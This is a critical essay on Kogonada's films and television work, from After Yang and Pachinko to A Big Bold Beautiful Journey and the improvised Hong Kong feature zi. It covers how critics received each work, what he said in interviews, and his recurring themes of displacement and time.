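Kogonada returned to this subject on an online panel on 22 June 2023. *Telling Stories about Technology in the Age of AI and ChatGPT* (Hewkin, 2023) quotes him as saying that in "a dominant white male narrative" anything other is traditionally a threat. He said Eastern science fiction tries harder to understand the other and what it intends, and that this influenced how he wrote Yang. That influence explains why nobody in *After Yang* has to fight a robot. But his contrast is too neat, because Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* and Spike Jonze's *Her* are both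 Western films that are tender towards their machines.

In September 2025, Kogonada confirmed in FLOOD Magazine's *Kogonada on Restoring the Possibility of Romance* that HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in Kubrick's *2001*, had inspired the GPS in *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey*.

### Did he avoid the question?

*After Yang* premiered at Cannes on 8 July 2021, in the Un Certain Regard section. In January 2022 it won the Alfred P. Sloan Feature Film Prize at Sundance, which goes to films about science or technology. It opened in 24 American cinemas on 4 March, and the television channel Showtime began streaming it the same day. It took $46,872 in its first weekend and only around $700,000 worldwide, less than *Columbus* had taken in America alone. The streaming release must explain some of the low takings. About nine in ten reviews were favourable.

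*Sight and Sound* published one of the less favourable reviews. BFI's *After Yang finds gif-sized glimpses of life after AI death* admires the film's tenderness but accuses Kogonada of retreating into mood whenever he nears a hard question. The film soon drops the subject of Jake's dislike of clones, and nobody responds when Yang wonders whether he is really Chinese. The magazine reviewed the Cannes version, but Kogonada's later changes wouldn't have addressed these complaints, since he mainly trimmed a conversation about one of Yang's previous owners.

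This is rather like van den Berg and Kiss's complaint that Kogonada's video essays have no clear thesis. His answer is similar, as he told Science & Film that the nice thing about making films instead of essays "is that you can present ambiguities".

Other critics think the restraint is the best thing about the film. Bodrojan praises Kogonada for never questioning "the validity of Yang's soul", and TheWrap expresses relief at an AI film that doesn't try to define humanity. Their argument is stronger. If Yang had to pass a test before anyone could mourn him, the film would be about the test, and Jake would learn to judge Yang when he needs to notice him. Such a test would also be hard to stage honestly, because Kogonada lets us know so little for certain.

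Leaving open the question about being Chinese is harder to excuse. TheWrap itself lists what it means to simulate a culture you have never experienced among the deeper questions the film makes room for, and that is more or less what *Sight and Sound* wanted Kogonada to pursue. He does offer part of an answer. When children at school tell Mika that Jake and Kyra aren't her real parents, Yang shows her a branch grafted onto a tree and says she belongs to the family tree in the same way. She replies, "Then, so are you," which accepts Yang as her brother but doesn't settle whether he is Chinese.

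This criticism is strongest when applied to the film's treatment of clones. Kogonada told Science & Film that he liked the contradiction in Jake, who considers himself very liberal but is prejudiced against clones. Jake then discovers that Ada, the person closest to Yang, is a clone, which ought to be a crisis for him. Ada could have told him a lot about what it is like to be a copy of someone else, but he mostly wants to ask her about Yang.

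## Why did he go from television and a studio film to a crew of seven?

*Pachinko*, by far the biggest production Kogonada had worked on, reached Apple TV+ on 25 March 2022, three weeks after *After Yang* opened in American cinemas. The eight-part series adapts Min Jin Lee's novel about four generations of a Korean family. Sunja grows up poor in Korea under Japanese occupation and moves to Osaka, where shopkeepers cheat Koreans or refuse to serve them. Decades later her grandson Solomon, who works in finance, has to persuade a landowner to sell her home. The novel tells the story in order, but the series' creator, Soo Hugh, cut back and forth between the periods. InsideHook's *Behind the Scenes of “Pachinko,” Apple’s Buzzy New Drama* quotes her as wondering whether the story was really "a conversation between time and between generations".

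Hugh gave episodes one, two, three and seven to Kogonada and the other four to Justin Chon, the director of *Gook* and *Blue Bayou*. Chon takes over just as Sunja leaves for Japan, which Kogonada called "the perfect handoff" in /Film's *Pachinko Directors Justin Chon And Kogonada On Uniting Their Styles*. They didn't shoot in that order, and Chon told Filmmaker's *Coexisting in the Same Universe* that a scene from the seventh episode might be shot on the same day as one from the second. In a separate interview with Filmmaker, the cinematographer Hoffmeister said the plan was for one crew to work continuously while the two directors took turns.

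Kogonada had expected to spend four months on *Pachinko*, a series about Koreans who can't feel at home in Japan, but with the pandemic it took eight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a sense of place and family link generations in ‘Pachinko’* (2022), the production spent four months in South Korea and four in Vancouver, and had to use Korean locations for Yokohama and Tokyo because it couldn't film in Japan as planned.

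It was also the first time he had handed his footage to other editors. In the third episode, the older Sunja (Yuh-Jung Youn) has lunch with Solomon (Jin Ha) and the landowner, and ends up talking about her past. Kogonada filmed Youn with a single camera that started wide and moved in very slightly as she began her monologue. He then shot a take without the move, so that the editors wouldn't have to stay on the shot. Youn was afraid he wouldn't be satisfied unless she cried. He compared her to the older Miles Davis, who could play one pure note, and told Filmmaker that "for me it was about the note".

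He found the job stressful. Ornelas reports in *Kogonada and Justin Chong on the Lessons Learned and Risks Worth Taking* that Kogonada and Chon once crossed paths and both thought, "Never again." Kogonada missed being the one making the decisions. He later decided that Hugh had given him more room than television usually does, and he compared himself to an artist hired to make something for a cathedral, where an architect has to fit the work in with everything else.

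Kogonada returned to television despite his "never again." He directed two episodes of *The Acolyte*, a 2024 *Star Wars* series. They show the same disastrous night twice, first mainly from a child's point of view and then from the Jedi's. He also agreed to direct a series about Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whose killers beat him to death in Detroit in 1982 and received only probation and fines. The production company Participant (2022) announced in August that year that Kogonada would write it with Christopher Radcliff. Participant closed in 2024, and FLOOD Magazine's September 2025 list of Kogonada's television work didn't include the Chin series.

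### What he means by displacement

*Pachinko* led Kogonada to explain what he means by displacement, a word he uses often. He told Filmmaker that when he asks himself where he fits in as an Asian person, "the only constant is that feeling of displacement and dislocation". To /Film he called it his "baseline". His identity rests on the feeling of not having a country, which helps to explain why he could relate so deeply to Sunja's family, who leave their homeland and then have to work out who they are and where they come from.

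He then extends the idea to everyone. He told /Film that change happens so fast that people are "fragmented", and that displacement "might be the human condition in our modern world". By October 2026 he no longer qualified the claim. He told Daniels that displacement is "the dominant feeling of the modern world", for people in a diaspora, in a post-colonial society and in general.

The wider claim is hard to test, and it could easily make the word "displacement" too weak to be useful. Somebody whose home town has changed beyond recognition has lost something, but Sunja has lost a country and lives among people who treat her as an inferior. Kogonada recognises this difficulty, and said in the same answer to /Film that displacement is specific and "a real thing" for those who have immigrated or whose families have. The general version is probably best read as an explanation of why he expects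 strangers to recognise themselves in his characters.

### Doors into the past

*A Big Bold Beautiful Journey* was the first feature he directed from somebody else's script. Seth Reiss, who co-wrote *The Menu*, had written it before Kogonada joined. David (Colin Farrell) finds his car clamped on the way to a wedding and rents a 1994 Saturn from a peculiar agency, whose staff insist that he take the GPS. He meets Sarah (Margot Robbie) at the wedding, but little comes of it. On the way home the GPS, voiced by Jodie Turner-Smith, asks whether he would like to go on a big bold beautiful journey. It sends him to a burger restaurant, where he finds Sarah, whose car won't start, and then directs them both to a series of doors standing in the countryside.

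Each door opens onto a memory. One leads to the museum that Sarah used to visit with her mother, who has since died. Another takes David back to school, where he sings the lead in a musical on the night a girl broke his heart. In Review Online describes two stranger scenes. David visits the hospital on the day of his own birth and reassures his terrified father, and later he takes his father's place and comforts his fifteen-year-old self.

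David and Sarah can talk back to their memories, change roles and try a scene differently, whereas the clips in Yang's memory bank never changed. Kogonada told Bui, in *A Big, Bold, Beautiful Kogonada Interview*, that the two probably aren't entering or altering the past, and he compared the process to "play therapy". He had treated remembering as a kind of audition in *After Yang*, and in this film he added a real audition at the car rental agency.

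The doors were his idea too. In Reiss's script the memories were inside real buildings by the roadside, but Kogonada remembered a play, probably in Chicago, with nothing on stage except a door. The actors went through it into the next room or into another time, and the audience believed them. He liked that David can ask how old he is, hear "12 or 15", and still look like Colin Farrell. This seemed to him "far better than special effects". Hayao Miyazaki's animated films were another model, because nobody in them stops to explain the magic. Joe Hisaishi, who writes the music for those films, composed the score, and Kogonada was too in awe of him to give notes.

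He wanted to find out whether people who have grown cynical can believe in love again. He told FLOOD Magazine that he had read an essay about the decline in marriages and relationships and wanted to understand why people had lost the desire. When Bui asked about the GPS that gives the directions, he said he was less interested in whether technology is a threat or a utopia than in how people find their way through their own lives. He pointed out that another age would have called him and Bui cyborgs, since they were both wearing glasses and talking over Zoom.

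Critics mostly disliked the film. In Review Online calls it "a therapy film in fantastical drag" and complains that it lacks spontaneity because the GPS announces each surprise in advance. The review also says that David and Sarah keep telling each other how badly they treat people but rarely behave badly on screen, and it compares some of the digitally enhanced settings to a screensaver. That last complaint is the most damaging because it goes against Kogonada's reason for using the doors. A door on a bare stage works because the audience has to imagine everything else, and a studio film with a large effects budget leaves them much less to imagine.

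Sony opened *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey* in 3,330 North American cinemas on 19 September 2025. Bahr (2025), in *September’s box office hot streak dies down the stretch*, reported that 37% of the reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Audiences gave it a B– in CinemaScore's opening-night poll, a grade that Ruimy (2025), in *BOMB*, rightly calls weak. According to The Numbers' *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey (2025)*, the opening weekend brought in $3.25 million, less than $1,000 per cinema, and by the third weekend more than four in five cinemas had dropped it. The film cost $45 million to make and took $20.1 million worldwide, $6.7 million of it in North America. It cost more than sixty times as much as *Columbus* and took about eighteen times as much.

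### Seven people in Hong Kong

Twelve days after the film opened, Kogonada was in Hong Kong, shooting the National Day fireworks for *zi*. He and Benjamin Loeb, the cinematographer of *After Yang* and *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey*, had talked for years about working without what Loeb calls "the machine of filmmaking". At first they had no story in mind. Kogonada told Daniels that they planned to meet in some city, film for a week or two, and work out in the editing what they had. Adams (2026), in *Kogonada Put Together the Perfect “Heist” Crew for “zi”*, says they listed five cities before choosing Hong Kong.

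Kogonada invited six people he trusted: Loeb, the producers Chung An and Christopher Radcliff (his intended partner on the Vincent Chin series), and the actors Michelle Mao, Jin Ha from *Pachinko* and Haley Lu Richardson from *Columbus*. Inverse (2026) reports that they all paid their own fares and had only a vague outline of the film. They scouted for three days, shot for three weeks and made up much of the dialogue as they went. All seven are credited as producers and own equal shares. The actors looked after their own costumes, and Kogonada saw Mao doing her laundry every morning so she would have something to wear the next day.

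The crew was slightly larger than seven. Sheldon Chau, a second cinematographer who happened to be in the city, joined them with his wife, Bonny, and both speak Cantonese. In Shepherd's *Benjamin Loeb FNF and Sheldon Chau / zi*, Chau recalls that on his first day Kogonada told him to watch the video essays again and then go out and find images of "Asian melancholy". Chau filmed empty corners and passing strangers while Loeb stayed with the actors.

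Loeb carried his equipment in two backpacks, focused the camera himself and used almost no lights. In the first few days he shot two 45-minute takes, following the actors for several kilometres up and down stairs and through traffic. Kogonada had no monitor. This way of working was nearly the opposite of his method on *Columbus*, where the compositions came first. He had a rough cut a week after filming ended, and *zi* premiered at Sundance on 24 January 2026.

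### A present that lags behind

Zi (Mao), a concert violinist, leaves a neurology clinic one morning knowing that she may have a brain tumour. She won't find out until the next day. In *zi*, an essay for a Hong Kong literary journal, Phi (2026) compares her situation to Agnès Varda's *Cléo from 5 to 7*, in which a singer walks around Paris waiting for a diagnosis. Zi visits her parents' graves. Then, coming out of a café, she sees herself across the street with a blonde woman she doesn't know.

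Later that day she meets the woman, Elle (Richardson), an American in a cheap yellow wig who wanted to be a dancer and now records the sounds of the city. A man who has been following them turns out to be Min (Ha), Elle's former fiancé and a researcher at Zi's clinic. That night Zi overhears Elle and Min on a balcony, trying to explain what is wrong with her. They guess that her experience of the present lags behind the actual present and that the lag will keep growing.

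If they are right, Zi's visions show the actual present rather than the future, and the night in Hong Kong, which she experiences as now, has already happened. Daniels's *Zi review* (2026) asks whether we are watching a woman's past "as she looks back from the future", and leaves the question open.

Loeb shot most of his scenes with a small digital camera, but for flashbacks and memories he used a Bolex, a hand-held 16mm film camera. Light leaked onto the film, and they kept the results. The flashes therefore look like old home movies, which gives viewers a clue even while Zi takes them for premonitions. Kogonada told Daniels that the film involves three different days and that only one of them has the Bolex's sense of "the past that eventually becomes the present". Richardson's mother, Valerie, plays an older Elle, which suggests that this day is many years away from the night of the fireworks.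 TheWrap's *‘Zi’ Review* (2026) notes that near the end we see in full what we had glimpsed only in flashes.

### His reasons

*zi* is much more likely to have been a reaction to making the studio film than to its poor box office. Many critics saw it as a reaction to the film's failure, but seven people can't easily have arranged a month abroad in the twelve days after a bad opening. At Sundance, Kogonada said that the safety nets on a big production encourage people to avoid risks, which creates so many layers of logistics that a director can no longer decide things on the day.

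In *zi*, Elle explains that she records sounds to keep going, not for money. Kogonada said the same was true of him, and that he needed to make the film to continue making films at all. He called it a reset and didn't intend it as an advertisement for his next studio job. He told Seattle Movies Daily (2026), in *A Temporal Dilemma*, that he had made some projects in a more conventional way and now wanted to be true to "the reason I want to make films".

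That reason has to do with time. In the same interview, he said that some films entertain him for a couple of hours, but the ones he loves stay with him for days. It took him years, he said, to understand that he was responding to how they handle time. He named Ozu, Varda and Chris Marker. He has always felt "both in time and out of time", which he connects with being an immigrant and with feeling like an outsider in general. Zi has the same trouble more literally. Min, a Korean who grew up in Hong Kong and went to boarding school in London, says that for her it is always the past, and Kogonada told Daniels that the same might be true of the city. The fireworks they filmed celebrate the founding of the People's Republic of China, and he knew well how complicated that is for people "caught between two imposed realities".

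He also returned to the passageways he had collected in his 2012 Ozu essay. *zi* is full of alleys and quiet staircases. He told Daniels that such places in Ozu rarely move the plot but deepen our connection to the passing of time. At Sundance he described cinema as a deep part of his memory. Cities he has never visited can feel like memories to him because he knows their streets from films.

Phi finds a great deal of Wong Kar-wai's *Chungking Express* in the film, including Elle's wig. But Mao grew up in Hong Kong and chose many of the locations with Loeb on the spur of the moment, and Phi thinks the city looks lived in rather than seen through a tourist's eyes.

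### Free or just thin?

Critics largely agree about what *zi* is like but disagree about whether it succeeds. TheWrap admires how little it explains and calls Mao's performance a breakout. *Zi review* finds it hypnotic and expects people to see it one day as a cornerstone of Kogonada's work. Inverse says the thin plot is "a feature, not a bug". SLUG Magazine's *Kogonada Films in Fragments in Zi* (2026) loved it too, but noted that users of the film site Letterboxd had given it roughly as many one-star ratings as five-star ones. At the start of November, 63% of the 30 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, a much higher share than for *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey* but far lower than for *Columbus*.

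Other reviews are more critical. BFI's *Zi* (2026) praises the atmosphere but says that Kogonada "has mistaken spontaneity and impulse for rich, affecting drama". The Film Stage's review finds the film stronger as a portrait of a city than as a story. The A.V. Club's *Neither Kogonada nor his characters can go home again* (2026) finds the actors stiff, especially Richardson, the conversations underdeveloped, and Zi's illness too vague for anyone in the film to react to.

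Within about four months, reviewers criticised Kogonada first for lacking spontaneity and then for relying on it too much. Both complaints can be right. Improvising suited Loeb, who could walk out of the hotel and find a bench under a dangling light bulb, but good dialogue is harder to find by chance. *Columbus* and *After Yang* had scripts, and people still quote lines from them. This film's best idea, the present that lags behind, is also its most carefully constructed, and BFI concedes that the idea has "something thoughtfully cinematic" in it, because a film also captures a moment and cuts it off from the present.

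Grasshopper Film bought the rights to *zi* in June and released it in the United States on 6 November 2026. The Metrograph cinema in New York began a season of Kogonada's work the same day. Six days later, *zi* opened in Seattle at a cinema that was halfway through a series of Ozu's films.
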